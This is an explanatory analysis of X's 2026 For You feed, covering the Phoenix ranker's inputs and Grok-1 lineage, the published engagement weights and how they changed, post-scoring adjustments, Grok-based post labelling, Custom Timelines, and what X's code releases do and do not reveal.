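Phoenix resembles other recommenders more than it resembles chatbots. HSTU, a design from researchers at Meta, also puts a user's history and the candidates into one sequence. *Attention in RecSys* (2026) explains that this lets the model learn, from the first layer on, which parts of the history matter for each candidate. HSTU uses a modified attention mask to score many candidates in one pass. LinkedIn's engineers have adapted generative language models to retrieve posts for its feed, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was working on merging such models with its recommenders, as Bekavac and Mayer report. Merging them would be a bigger change than training a transformer on clicks.

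### The ranker does not read posts

*Recsys model* lists the ranker's inputs in the early code: hashed IDs for the viewer, the posts and their authors, the viewer's past reactions, and the part of X where each interaction took place. The list contains no text, images or video, and no embedding calculated from them. Another Mintlify page includes "post content embeddings" among the inputs, but the name is misleading because the code looks them up by post ID. The May version of *Phoenix* shows the same inputs as the January version.

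If X replaced every word of a post but kept its ID, author and reactions, the ranker's prediction would not change. Two posts with the same text and author would have different IDs and could get different predictions.

The ranker can still learn a post's subject indirectly, much as SimClusters did. When hockey fans like a post and other people scroll past it, training adjusts the post's embedding so that the model predicts more likes from hockey fans.

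The input list also helps explain why data on mutuals was missing, as Bier admitted in July. Home Mixer was already fetching that data in May, but the ranker's inputs had no field for it.

The versions of Phoenix published in January and May use little besides IDs and reactions, so they depend more heavily on engagement than the 2023 ranker, which used thousands of inputs. Language-model judgements can still affect the feed outside the ranker. The May release includes Grox, a separate service that classifies posts for purposes such as spam detection.

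### What X took from Grok-1

X's documentation describes the transformer as a port of Grok-1, whose code xAI had released publicly. X reused the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and the calculations inside them, including the attention mechanism and the rotary position embeddings. X replaced the network's input and output stages, so Phoenix starts from tables of users, posts and authors instead of a language model's table of word pieces, and it predicts reactions instead of the next word piece.

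Grok-1's ability to use language is in the numbers it learned during training, not in its architecture. X says it trained the public Phoenix model on engagement data, and its README doesn't mention starting from Grok-1's trained numbers. Those numbers would be of little use in a model that receives no words. Improving the Grok chatbot doesn't automatically improve the ranker either. SpaceXAI lists the feed code and Grok-1 as separate projects, and it last updated Grok-1 in August 2024.

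The May release made it possible to test some of this. Bessi (2026), who writes about machine learning, described it as a change from an "open source dump" to a "runnable system". The release included a small trained model, which X's main README describes as having 256-dimensional embeddings (256 numbers each), 4 attention heads and 2 layers. An attention head is one of several sets of attention shares that a layer calculates in parallel. The more detailed *Phoenix* README instead lists 128 dimensions, 4 heads and 4 layers for the same release.

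The file sizes don't resolve the conflict. Three tables of a million rows would take up about 1.5 gigabytes with either 128 four-byte numbers or 256 two-byte numbers per row, and both are close to the 1.4 gigabytes that X lists. Either way, the model is tiny, and X says that the production version has more layers and wider embeddings. In the small model, the lookup tables hold numbers tied to the IDs of users, posts and authors. They are more than 400 times larger than the rest of the ranker, which takes up about 3 megabytes.

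X supplied an example viewer who had liked and lingered on three posts, one each about the National Football League, the National Basketball Association and the National Hockey League. The program retrieves 200 of the 537,000 sports posts and prints the predicted reactions to each. Anyone who wants to change the viewer's history has to enter post IDs, author IDs and reaction codes, because the program doesn't accept text. Because every post in the collection is about sports, the demonstration can't show how well Phoenix separates sports from other subjects, such as politics.

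In August X went much further and published the code it uses to train and run Phoenix in production, Antipov reports. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run the ranker themselves, as quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But they can't run the exact model behind the live feed. X withheld that model's trained numbers and the code that builds each viewer's history of actions, according to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release.

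Phoenix still does not appear to be a language model after the August release. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes the same basic design, in which the model combines a learned embedding of the viewer with recent interactions, isolates the candidates and predicts each reaction separately. It does not mention text or images as inputs to the ranker, but this is weaker evidence than the complete list of inputs for the earlier code, because a summary can omit some inputs. X could add an embedding of each post's content without changing the rest of the design.

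## How predictions become a ranking

Phoenix makes about 60 separate predictions for each candidate post in the August 2026 code. A short piece of arithmetic outside the transformer uses these predictions to put the posts in a single order. It determines, for example, whether a post the viewer will probably like goes above one the viewer might argue with. X's engineers can change the numbers used in this arithmetic without retraining the model.

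### The formula and its weights

X's main README, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, gives the calculation in one line:

Final score = Σ (weight × P(action))

This is the same kind of weighted sum that Twitter used in 2023. P(action) is the predicted probability of one reaction, and Σ means adding up the weighted probabilities of all the reactions.

The January and May releases included this formula without the weights. That was a serious omission, because the same formula can reward arguments or discourage them, depending on the weights. X published the weights on 13 August. Antipov and the design firm Foreground Digital, in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), both took them from the repository, and their figures agree. The table also includes the early December values reported by one user, who reads each release with Claude's help. A dash marks a value missing from that user's summary.

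| Predicted reaction of this viewer | Weight, 13 August | Weight, early December |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Replies | 5 | – |
| Replies to a mutual's original post | 20 | 20 |
| Quotes it | 5 | – |
| Sends it in a direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 | 4 |
| Shares it another way | 2 | – |
| Reposts it | 1 | – |
| Likes it | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Clicks on it | 0.4 | 0.274 |
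| Opens a link in it | 0.2 | – |
| Opens a photo or video | 0.05 | – |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Marks it "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reports it | −234 | −234 |

Some predictions have no effect on the score. In August, the chance that a viewer would visit the author's profile had a weight of 0. The weight for opening a link was small but positive, which fits Bier's statement that X had stopped penalising links.

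For viewing time, the model predicts a number of seconds rather than a probability. Each second had a weight of 0.004, so ten predicted seconds would add 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions, so this comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that the better viewing-time predictions Musk announced in October could noticeably change posts' rankings even if X left the weight alone.

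### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

Soon after the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The same day, the X user Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, "One report can destroy your entire post."

The division is correct, but the claim is about likes and reports that people have already made, while the weights apply to probabilities. A post's score for the next viewer depends on how likely that viewer is to like it, report it and so on. If 500 people have liked the post and one has reported it, neither number appears in the sum.

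On 14 August X's engineers added a comment to the code to correct the mistake. They explained that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence on the score. A like has a weight of 0.5, so a report would need a weight of more than 500 (0.5 × 1,000) for its average effect on the score to be as large. X chose 234, so on average the possibility of a report lowers the score by less than half as much as the possibility of a like raises it.

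Reports matter much more for posts that are unusually likely to attract them. A 1-in-468 chance that the viewer will report a post lowers its score as much as a certain like would raise it. This is the accurate version of the 468 claim, and the penalty is still strong because few posts are certain to get a like from any given viewer.

A real report can also change later predictions, because Phoenix learns from it. Antipov writes that, according to X's comments, a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the post appeared in the home feed of the person reacting. If members of a group chat open a post through a shared link and report it together, their reports should therefore have little effect on its ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still trigger moderation or affect other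 systems outside the formula.

People make the same mistake with positive weights, and it was common long before Phoenix. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an article on the 2023 release from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, described a reply as worth 27 retweets, though it warned that key details were missing. In August 2026, the popular version was that a copied link is worth 40 likes. *X published the real rules of reach* cites another comment in the code, according to which the weights reflect both how much X values a reaction and how often it happens. Part of the weight of 20 therefore makes up for how few people copy links.

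The weights alone can't establish Social Media Today's conclusion, drawn from a Business Insider reporter's analysis, that Phoenix focuses mainly on driving shares and gives likes less importance. A post's score also depends on how likely the viewer is to take each action. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score and the chance of a copied link adds 0.02.

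### Two posts compared

An example with invented probabilities shows how the terms interact. Post A is pleasant, and the viewer may well like it. Post B is more provocative, and the viewer is four times as likely to reply to it but also more likely to dismiss or report it.

| Reaction | Weight | Post A: chance | Post A: adds | Post B: chance | Post B: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 | 3% | 0.0150 |
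| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.0250 | 2% | 0.1000 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.1% | 0.0200 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.0432 | 0.15% | −0.0648 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.0023 | 0.01% | −0.0234 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0495** | | **0.0468** |

Post A scores slightly higher than post B. If X counted only the positive reactions, post B would score higher, at 0.135 to post A's 0.095. But post B's 1-in-10,000 chance of a report lowers its score by more than its 3% chance of a like raises it.

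The ranking also depends on whether the viewer follows each post's author, because X multiplies the scores of out-of-network posts by 0.75. If the viewer follows the author of post B but not the author of post A, post A's score falls to 0.0371 and post B moves ahead, although the predictions haven't changed.

### How X has changed the weights

The order of these sums depends on the relative sizes of the weights, since multiplying every weight by the same number would leave it unchanged. By early December X had raised the weight of a like by about 42% but had not changed the weights for copied links and reports. As a result, a copied link went from 40 times the weight of a like to about 28 times, and a report went from 468 times to about 330.

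X changed the weight for "not interested" more often. It was −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 at the start of December. The penalty grew relative to the weights for replies from mutuals and copied links, but it fell from about 86 to about 79 times the weight of a like, because X raised the weight of likes by a larger percentage.

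The first two of these increases were exactly 10% each, which suggests that people (or an automated test they set up) were trying out round steps, rather than that a model learned the weight from data. In the Knight First Amendment Institute commentary on the 2023 system, Narayanan saw an advantage in heavy penalties like this, because users can improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. The drawback is that few users will know that one menu option has such a large effect.

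Under the new weights, if an ordinary reply still has a weight of 5, post A scores 0.0577 and post B scores 0.0343. The out-of-network discount lowers post A's score to 0.0433, which is still higher than post B's. On these sums alone, a viewer who would have seen post B first in August would see post A first in December. Changing two weights would be enough to reverse the order, even if Phoenix made identical predictions on both dates.

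### The bonus for mutuals

The largest adjustment to a single weight applies to posts by mutuals. If the viewer and the author follow each other, and the post is an original rather than a reply or repost, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5. If post B came from a mutual, its 2% chance of a reply would add 0.4 instead of 0.1, and its August score would rise from 0.0468 to 0.3468. Post A would gain much less from the same bonus, reaching 0.1245, because the viewer is less likely to reply to it. The bonus therefore promotes a friend's post much more if the viewer is likely to reply than if they would only enjoy reading it.

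Bier explained the purpose of this rule in August. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said the reply predictor was the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke, because angry replies led people to see more of the same. X responded by giving the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which he said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The boost in the published code is smaller, since adding 15 to a weight of 5 makes it four times as large.

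The rule deals with anger indirectly. Phoenix predicts whether a viewer will reply, but not whether the reply will be kind or furious. X kept the ordinary weight for replies to strangers and relied on friends' posts to push provocative ones further down. This can work for people with many mutuals who post original material, but it offers little to someone who mostly follows celebrities and newspapers, which rarely follow back. In the quoted statement, Bier gave no data to support the order-of-magnitude reduction he claimed.

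The August weights partly support his claim that X no longer favours replies. A reply had 10 times the weight of a like for most posts, well below the 2023 ratio, but 40 times the weight for original posts by mutuals (accounts that follow each other). X has since built a switch that would remove the reply term from the scores of posts that the Grok language model has labelled as fishing for replies.

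### From score to position

The weighted sum doesn't fix a post's place in the feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five further adjustments in the August code.

The first deals with negative scores. Multiplying −0.08 by 0.75 gives −0.06, which is higher, so the discount on strangers' posts would otherwise raise the scores of the worst ones. X avoids this by squeezing all negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, below the scores of all other posts.

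skills.sh's *x algo scoring* quotes the January version of this step. The software adds the combined size of the negative weights to the score, divides by a total for all the weights and multiplies by a small constant. If those three numbers were 9, 10 and 0.1, a score of −3 would become 0.06 and a score of −6 would become 0.03. Posts with scores of zero or more simply have the constant added, so they start at 0.1. The bad posts keep their order, and all of them stay at the bottom. The worked example above leaves out this constant. That makes no difference between two posts from followed accounts, but X applies the 0.75 discount after adding the constant, so a larger constant makes the discount cost a stranger's post more. With the December weights, post A as a stranger's post would keep its lead over post B only if the constant were below about 0.036.

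The second adjustment helps new authors. In August it applied to posts with fewer than 1,000 views by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. Antipov adds that the post had to be less than 24 hours old and that some settings depended on the user's experimental group. The software could raise one such post's score enough to put it around fifteenth or sixteenth place. By December X had raised the follower limit to 50,000 and begun showing these posts only to people who read the posts' language.

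The third reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author. The published settings are a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25, which is easy to misread as halving the second post's score. The percentages in *A Like Is Worth 0.5* fit this formula:

Multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

Here k is the number of posts by the same author that rank higher. The first post has k = 0 and keeps its full score. The second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. Four posts by one author that each scored 0.1, again leaving out the constant, would end up at 0.1, 0.0625, 0.0438 and 0.0344. Post A from the example, at 0.0495, would rank between the second and the third.

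The reduction applies to all the candidates in one ranking of one viewer's feed, and those can include posts from the past two days. Someone who opens X once in the evening could have an author's morning and afternoon posts in the same ranking. *X published the real rules of reach* advises authors to space out their posts, on the grounds that the reduction applies only to posts made minutes apart, but that seems too simple. Spacing helps mainly with viewers who check often, because X removes posts they have already seen.

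The fourth adjustment multiplies the scores of out-of-network posts by 0.75. A stranger's post therefore needs a score about a third higher to tie with an original post from an account the viewer follows. The August code applies the same multiplier to replies and reposts from followed accounts, so following an account gives an advantage only to its original posts. X has also written a much lower multiplier for brand-new viewers, 0.00001, which is off by default and would fill their feeds almost entirely with posts from accounts they follow.

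The last adjustment adds the variety that Phoenix can't provide, because it scores each post in isolation. X uses a determinantal point process (DPP), a mathematical method for choosing a set of items that are both good and different from each other. In the textbook version, the value of a pair of posts with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s is:

Value = q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Suppose two jokes each have a quality of 1, and their similarity is 0.9. The pair has a value of 1 − 0.81, or 0.19. Pairing one of the jokes with a news post of quality 0.8 and a similarity to the joke of 0.1 gives 0.64 × 0.99, or about 0.63, so the method would choose the joke and the news post. X applies its own version to roughly the top 150 candidates. One setting, which was 0.65 in August, controls the balance between scores and variety, and moving it closer to 1 would favor scores. The software then sorts the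 chosen posts by score again.

The ranking can still change before it appears on the screen. If several posts from one conversation remain, the software keeps only the highest-scoring one. It can then rearrange ordinary posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable content.

### The rules that survived

X has claimed since January to have eliminated "most heuristics", which nobody can check without an agreed way to count heuristics. The claim is plausible for the ranker's inputs, where helloai contrasts the new design with the hundreds of hand-engineered features in the 2023 code. It is much less convincing for the steps after the predictions.

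The rewrite kept two of the best-known rules from 2023 unchanged. The August 2026 code lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts by the same percentages as Twitter's code did, and it still multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by 0.75. Bekavac and Mayer also found that multiplier in the September 2025 code, though only as a default that X could override in production. Engineers replaced nearly everything around these numbers, but apparently either saw no reason to change them or had no model that could replace them.

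The 48-hour limit on the age of posts is another fixed rule. The software applies it before ranking, so older posts never get a score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calls a single 48-hour cutoff too broad a description, because the code sets separate age limits for several sources of candidates. Two days is probably the usual limit, with different limits for some sources.

People clearly wrote the smaller rules too. A video shorter than ten seconds can't earn the points for a video view. A filter for Brazil's 2026 elections removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with electoral law. Since claiming to have removed most of its old rules, X has also added new ones, including the bonus for mutuals in July and the language condition for small authors in December. The December code also contained a rule, not yet switched on, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if its reposts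 exceeded 7% of its likes.

Some of these fixed rules are ordinary good engineering. A model that scores posts one at a time can't account for the four posts by the same person already in a feed, so a separate step has to. Meeting a legal requirement also shouldn't depend on whether a neural network learns it. Deleting all heuristics, as Musk promised, was probably never a sensible goal. But a viewer's feed still depends heavily on fixed rules, and in the example above, one of them was enough to swap the two posts.

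### Did X stop using engagement metrics?

The best case for X's description rests on the inputs that its ranker no longer uses. The 2023 ranker had thousands of inputs, including many that engineers had calculated from past engagement. The published inputs of the January and May versions of Phoenix don't include counts of a post's likes, reposts or replies. If "engagement metrics" means the numbers displayed under a post, X can fairly say that its ranker stopped taking them as hand-built inputs. The evidence for the August version is weaker because the available accounts of it don't include a complete list of inputs.

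Other parts of the system still use those numbers. According to the May README, X added a component that attaches engagement counts to candidate posts. In the December code, early likes help determine which new post by a small author is shown to strangers as a trial. The same reader of the code found that a post's first like and its 32nd like each open another route by which strangers can find it. These plain counts of likes affect whether a post becomes a candidate or gets a boost.

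The likes also affect the ranking through training, which changes the ranker's predictions for similar viewers, so removing the like count from its inputs doesn't remove their influence. An expert quoted by Leibniz-HBI in January likewise said that the model had learned during training to treat posts with many likes, replies or retweets as potentially interesting to others.

The scoring formula is the strongest evidence against the press reports. Every published term in the sum is a prediction of something the viewer will do, such as liking a post, copying its link, looking at it for a number of seconds or reporting it. No published term measures whether a post is accurate, well written or useful. If X set all the weights to zero, every post would have the same score, and the software could rank them only by its fixed rules.

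X still ranks posts by the engagement it expects from each viewer, as Twitter did in 2023, although it has replaced the network that makes the predictions and most of the information it uses. X's README calls the final score a weighted combination of "predicted engagements". The reports in March named likes, reposts and follows as signals that X was leaving behind, but five months later the published weights for those three predictions were 0.5, 1 and 4. By December, X had given predicted likes more influence on the score.

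## Where the Grok language model reads and labels posts

Phoenix predicts likes and replies without using the post's text. X also runs a language model that reads posts and gives them Grok labels, such as "spam" or a topic. Other programs can use a label to remove a post, change its score or place it in a feed about one subject. The published code is fairly clear about what the labels can do, but it is often much harder to tell which uses X has switched on.

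### The labels in the 2025 code

Bekavac and Mayer found an early version of this system in the code X released in September 2025. Grok assessed each post once, and the software stored the results. When a post later became a candidate for someone's feed, the software could retrieve its results and attach 13 pieces of information to the post.

Six of these concerned safety and quality. They marked gore, adult content, violence, spam and low quality, and scored the post for "slop", slang for worthless content that is often mass-produced with AI. Another six described the post: its main topic, a fuller record of its topics, its tags, its political inclination, a flag for text recognition in images and a "sunny score" of unclear meaning. The last recorded Grok's raw output.

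After ranking, four filters could use the labels to remove gore, adult content, violence and spam. The labels could also affect the ranking itself, both as inputs to the model X used at the time and through a multiplier on a post's score. The published inputs to Phoenix, the ranker in the 2026 design, don't include the labels, so that design can only use them before or after Phoenix runs.

The labels and filters were off by default, with one switch for the labels and another for each filter. X can override these defaults on its own servers without changing the public code, so the release can't show whether the filters removed any posts from users' feeds.

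The release also doesn't define "slop" or "low quality". X left out the prompt, the written instructions it gives the model, which is where the definitions would be. Bekavac and Mayer warn against guessing the criteria from a label's name. They cite Meta's AI agent Muse, whose "safety blocklist" includes the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

### The political label

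The political label's values include left, right and neutral. X's engineers wrote in a comment that the label was "used only for metrics tracking" and did not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer looked for any filter, multiplier or model input that used the label and found none, so the comment matches the public code.

The code does count the labels, however. If a viewer opens the feed and gets 35 posts, of which Grok has labelled 8 as left, 12 as right and 15 as neutral, the software can log those three numbers with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default. Separate code stores each post's full set of labels, including the political one, in the viewer's cache of scored posts.

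To tell whether its feed favors one side, X has to classify posts and count what the feed shows, but totals across all users would be enough for that. Counts tied to user IDs would gradually form a record of the political content each person sees, which could be useful for advertising or for training other models. Bekavac and Mayer could not rule out such uses because the release doesn't include the programs that might read the logs.

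### Grox, the service that reads posts

X published much more of the labelling software in May 2026, under the name Grox. *X For You Feed Algorithm* lists Grox's tasks as spam detection, sorting posts into categories and enforcing X's policies. Grox contains classifiers, which assign labels, and embedders, which calculate embeddings from a post's content.

The embedders' embeddings would immediately place a new post near older posts on the same subject, unlike the embeddings Phoenix looks up by post ID. This is the best technical basis for Musk's promise to small accounts. But the README does not connect the embedders to Phoenix, so their role in the live feed is unknown.

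*The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, by Aras, traces how Grox processes a post. One check returns a quality score, a description, tags, topic categories, a slop score and a score related to minors. It also records whether Grok can edit the post's image. The file is called "banger initial screen". "Banger" is slang for a very good post, so X apparently wanted Grok to look for hits as well as spam. The code saves these results, but Aras could not determine how the feed uses them. The prompts are missing here too.

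A second program scores replies from 0 to 3. It considers the surrounding conversation, because a reply like "only on Tuesdays" could be a helpful answer to one question and make no sense as an answer to another. Aras could not find where X uses this score either.

The August release showed more of how X handles replies. According to *excluded to reduce gameability*, by the blogger onyxdigital, a language model reads a thread and picks out replies that look like coordinated spam. Fixed checks then confirm or discard each detection. If the checks confirm one, the software sets the reply's ranking score to zero and can attach a safety label that limits its reach. Using both methods makes sense because a language model can recognise the same pitch in different words, and the fixed checks can catch some of its mistakes.

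People whose replies Grok demotes may not be able to find out. In *Demoted, but not labelled*, onyxdigital reports that X released a tool that shows users their labels, but that the software can demote replies from some accounts without adding the label. X's engineers wrote in the code that they had left out the prompts "to reduce gameability". This is a valid concern because spammers would study the prompts closely, but leaving them out also prevents honest users from studying them.

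X has kept revising its rules on reply spam. The user who reads each release with Claude's help found 30-day labels for very fast replies, gibberish and "llm slop". On 24 November X exempted replies to posts that mention the replier by name. In early December it also exempted people who answer someone's reply to them, although a week earlier a test in X's code had required that they not be exempt. The exemptions suggest that the labels had been applied to ordinary conversations, or that X's engineers feared they would be.

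### From publication to position

The newest labels, which mark posts written to get replies, shares or clicks, are more directly connected to the For You feed. They were switched off when X added them to the code on 19 November. The table shows how the software, as of early December, would handle a post that says, "Which city has the best pizza? Reply and I'll rank every answer."

| Step | What happens to the post | Is it live? |
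|---|---|---|
| Reading | Grox assigns topics, tags, a quality score and a slop score | Topic sorting is live in Custom Timelines; the other scores are unconfirmed |
| Bait check | Grok's spam check labels it as fishing for replies, and the software adds the label for clicks | Apparently on in the December code |
| Prediction | Phoenix predicts reactions from IDs and past behaviour, without the text | Yes, according to X |
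| Label lookup | The feed software checks the bait labels of the top 200 candidates | On in the December code |
| Scoring | The software leaves predicted replies and clicks out of the post's score | Unknown, because one switch is not public |
| Safety check | A filter removes selected posts marked as spam, violence or gore | In the published code since at least May; live settings unknown |

The user who reported the lookup thinks the scoring step is probably live too, because X would be unlikely to check 200 posts for every feed and then ignore the results. This is a reasonable guess, but companies do test new steps by running them without using the results. Bekavac and Mayer found an example in the 2025 code, where X's software fetched old videos as a test and discarded them.

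If the step is live, it could have a large effect. Post B, the provocative post in the earlier example, scored 0.0343 with the December weights, including 0.1 from its 2% chance of a reply. A reply-bait label would remove that contribution and lower the score to −0.0657, and X places posts with negative scores below all others. The same label would lower post A, which people were more likely to enjoy than to answer, from 0.0577 to 0.0327, so its score would stay positive. The label would also cancel the bonus for mutuals, so if post B came from a mutual, it would score −0.0657 instead of 0.3343.

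This is the clearest case of Grok's reading of a post overriding predicted engagement in the For You score. But the label only lowers scores, and the code gives no bonus to the more thoughtful posts competing with the pizza post. The score of a post without the label still depends on the reactions Phoenix predicts.

Other labels can exclude a post from some feeds. According to the same user's reading of the December code, a post labelled as insulting people never reaches the For You feeds of non-followers. If X's software flags three of an account's latest five posts as adult content, it labels the whole account.

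### The October changes

In October 2026, Musk announced better predictions of viewing time and of whether people read a post to the end. These changes concern users' behaviour and are not a further move towards judging content. IBTimes UK described them as proposed models for both retrieval and ranking, and noted that X had not explained the rollout or how much the new predictions would count.

Neither change requires a model to judge what a post says, so a long conspiracy theory could benefit from the time people spend reading it as much as a long, careful article could. The changes could give silent readers more influence relative to people who like and reply.

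The two predictions can also favor different posts. If a viewer would spend a minute on a long essay before giving up halfway, but would finish a short joke in ten seconds, the essay would score higher on viewing time and the joke on completion. Using both would help X find long posts that people finish, which neither measure can do well alone.

The December code gave a weight of 0.385 to the prediction that a viewer would click into a post and stay at least ten seconds. It also included a prediction that the viewer would finish a video longer than 30 seconds, but this had a weight of zero and so did not affect the ranking.

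### Choosing feeds by topic

Users have more control over how Grok's reading of posts affects their feeds when they choose topics themselves. In March 2026, X tested a filter in selected regions that let users show or hide nine topics in the For You feed, including politics, the Iran conflict and crypto (Roboin, *X is testing a new feature that lets you customize topics*, 2026).

A larger feature, Custom Timelines, followed on 22 April. It let users pin feeds about particular topics to the home tab, next to For You and Following. This was narrower than putting Grok "in charge of your timeline", as Roth (2026) described it in The Verge article *X is going to let Grok curate your timeline*. PoweredByAI's *Hands on with X’s new AI-powered custom feeds* (2026), a reposted TechCrunch article, reported that there were over 75 topics. X said it used Grok both to build the feeds and to personalise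 them.

MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026) reported that only Premium subscribers on iOS had access at first, and that Android access would follow "soon". Users could pin up to ten topic feeds, each with an advertisement in the second slot, according to daily.dev's *Hands on with X's new AI-powered custom feeds*. The topics ranged from broad ones such as sports to narrower ones such as wrestling, robotics and pets. Social Media Today described the idea as very similar to the swipeable topic feeds that Twitter tried in 2019.

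But the sorting method was new. Roya News' *X Launches New AI Feature for Custom Content* (2026) explained that Grok classifies posts by their content rather than by keywords or hashtags. A keyword search for "jaguar" would mix up posts about the cat, the car and the American football team. A language model can usually tell which one a post is about, even if the post never uses the word.

Custom Timelines are the best evidence that Grok's reading of posts affects what people see, because X has released them to users and posts qualify for them by topic. Reactions still affect the order of posts. According to MacRumors, X said the filters worked even better for topics a user already engages with, so Grok's topic labels seem to narrow the choice of posts and the user's history then helps to personalise it.

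X also closed Communities, a feature that let users form groups around a subject. Roya News reported that the closure followed a decline in use. Members chose to post in a community, whereas Grok decides which posts belong in a Custom Timeline. People no longer have to organise a group, but an author whose posts Grok misclassifies has no obvious way to get them into the right feed.

On the same day, X released a tool that lets users snooze a topic, hiding it from their For You feed for 24 hours. Topic labels therefore affect the main feed of anyone who uses the tool. If someone snoozes politics, whether they see a post about farm subsidies could depend on whether Grok labels it politics or business.

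### Adjusting the feed by asking Grok

Musk had promised that by December 2025 users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok, but the feature was still a prototype in June 2026. A screenshot that Roboin published shows the request "More funny content, less politics". In a video that Bier posted, Grok turned a written request into percentage sliders for topics such as AI, gaming and sports, which the user could then adjust.

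The request in the screenshot shows why this is hard. A topic slider can easily handle "less politics", but humor is harder because a post can be funny about any topic. Bier doubted that toggles could express what people want from an algorithm. He also raised the problem of turning even perfectly stated preferences into a feed, and asked whether, after an earthquake or a terrorist attack, X should override a user's choice to avoid news and politics.

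Bier said that Custom Timelines and Snooze Topics, which have both shipped, already helped power users. A year after Musk's deadline, there is no sign that X has released the feed that users could adjust by written request.

### One reading for every viewer

Reading a post before anyone reacts to it helps new authors most, because Phoenix has almost no information about their first posts. X could combine Grok's topic labels with the topics users follow to show such a post to interested strangers before anyone has liked it. Custom Timelines can likewise find posts for someone who has just chosen a topic and has no history with it.

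The disadvantage is that a single mistake can affect every viewer, because Grok's label for a post is the same in all feeds, while Phoenix's errors can vary from viewer to viewer. If Grok mislabels a sincere question as reply bait, the post can lose its predicted replies in every feed at once. Few people will then see it and reply, so there will be little evidence that the label was wrong.

Even an accurate classifier could make many such mistakes, because most posts are innocent. The real rates are not public, but as a hypothetical example, suppose that 1% of 100 million daily posts fish for replies, and that Grok catches 95% of those but also wrongly labels 2% of the others. It would label 950,000 posts correctly and 1.98 million incorrectly. About two-thirds of the labels would be wrong, even though 98% of ordinary posts passed the check.

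Political bias is a more serious concern because it would not be random. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had changed the chatbot's instructions so that it assumed media viewpoints were biased. This shows that the company is willing to change Grok's instructions on a politically sensitive matter, and a similar change to a labelling prompt could affect millions of posts without any change to the public code. It does not show that the feed labels lean right, since the labelling prompts are separate and could be neutral.

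Labels that sound neutral could do more harm than the label for political inclination, which had no effect on ranking in the 2025 code. If Grok labeled attacks on one party as insults more readily than equally harsh attacks on the other, posts by the first party's critics would be kept out of strangers' feeds more often, even though no rule mentioned politics. Bekavac and Mayer cite research showing that political biases in language models carry over into tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation.

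Researchers could test for this with pairs of posts that are identical except for the party they attack. Running the pairs through the public Grok chatbot would be easy but not very informative, because X's labels depend on prompts that it has not published. Even with the prompts, a fair test would also need a sample of the labels X stored, because a language model can label the same post differently from one run to the next.

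## What outsiders can verify from the published code

When Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023, Musk wrote that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer quote this post in their audit. X has since published much more of the system, enough to settle many arguments about how the feed works. But outsiders can't yet predict what users will see with the accuracy Musk described, because X hasn't released its full-size trained model or all of its live settings.

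### What X released and when

The 2023 release was incomplete, as CSMaP, the New York University center, noted at the time. Musk promised regular updates, and Bekavac and Mayer found two substantial ones in the repository's history, in July 2023 and September 2025. Social Media Today was therefore not quite right when it wrote in August 2026 that X had never delivered any. But the two updates came more than two years apart, and Musk had said that the live algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours.

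The September 2025 update added 65,319 lines at once, bringing the total to about 615,000. Four months later, X started again with a separate repository of about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines, according to Paul in *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*. The new repository was less than 2% as long as the old one, though PPC Land called it "the complete source code". According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers thought the release was of little use to anyone trying to understand how X works in 2026.

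| Release | What X added | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, older repository | Grok labels and filters; an early Phoenix, off by default | Ranking weights, trained models, prompts, live settings |
| 20 January 2026, new repository | A short, rewritten version of the feed software, built around Phoenix | Ranking weights, a trained model |
| 15 May 2026 | A small trained Phoenix and a program to run it; Grox; the code that places advertisements | Ranking weights, the full-size model, prompts |
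| 13 August 2026 | Production weights; visibility filters; spam and abuse scoring; SimClusters; the code that trains and runs Phoenix | The full-size trained model, prompts, some live settings |
| September to December 2026 | Frequent changes to weights, labels and rules | The same, including at least one ranking switch |

The August release was by far the most useful. According to onyxdigital, it has 370,523 lines. Antipov says X included artificial data and smaller configurations so that people could experiment without its servers.

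The August code suggests that the January release was incomplete. The January and May repositories contained only Rust and Python. Almost a third of the August code is in Scala and Java, according to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*, and those languages make up most of the older repository. X had apparently left out older software that it was still using.

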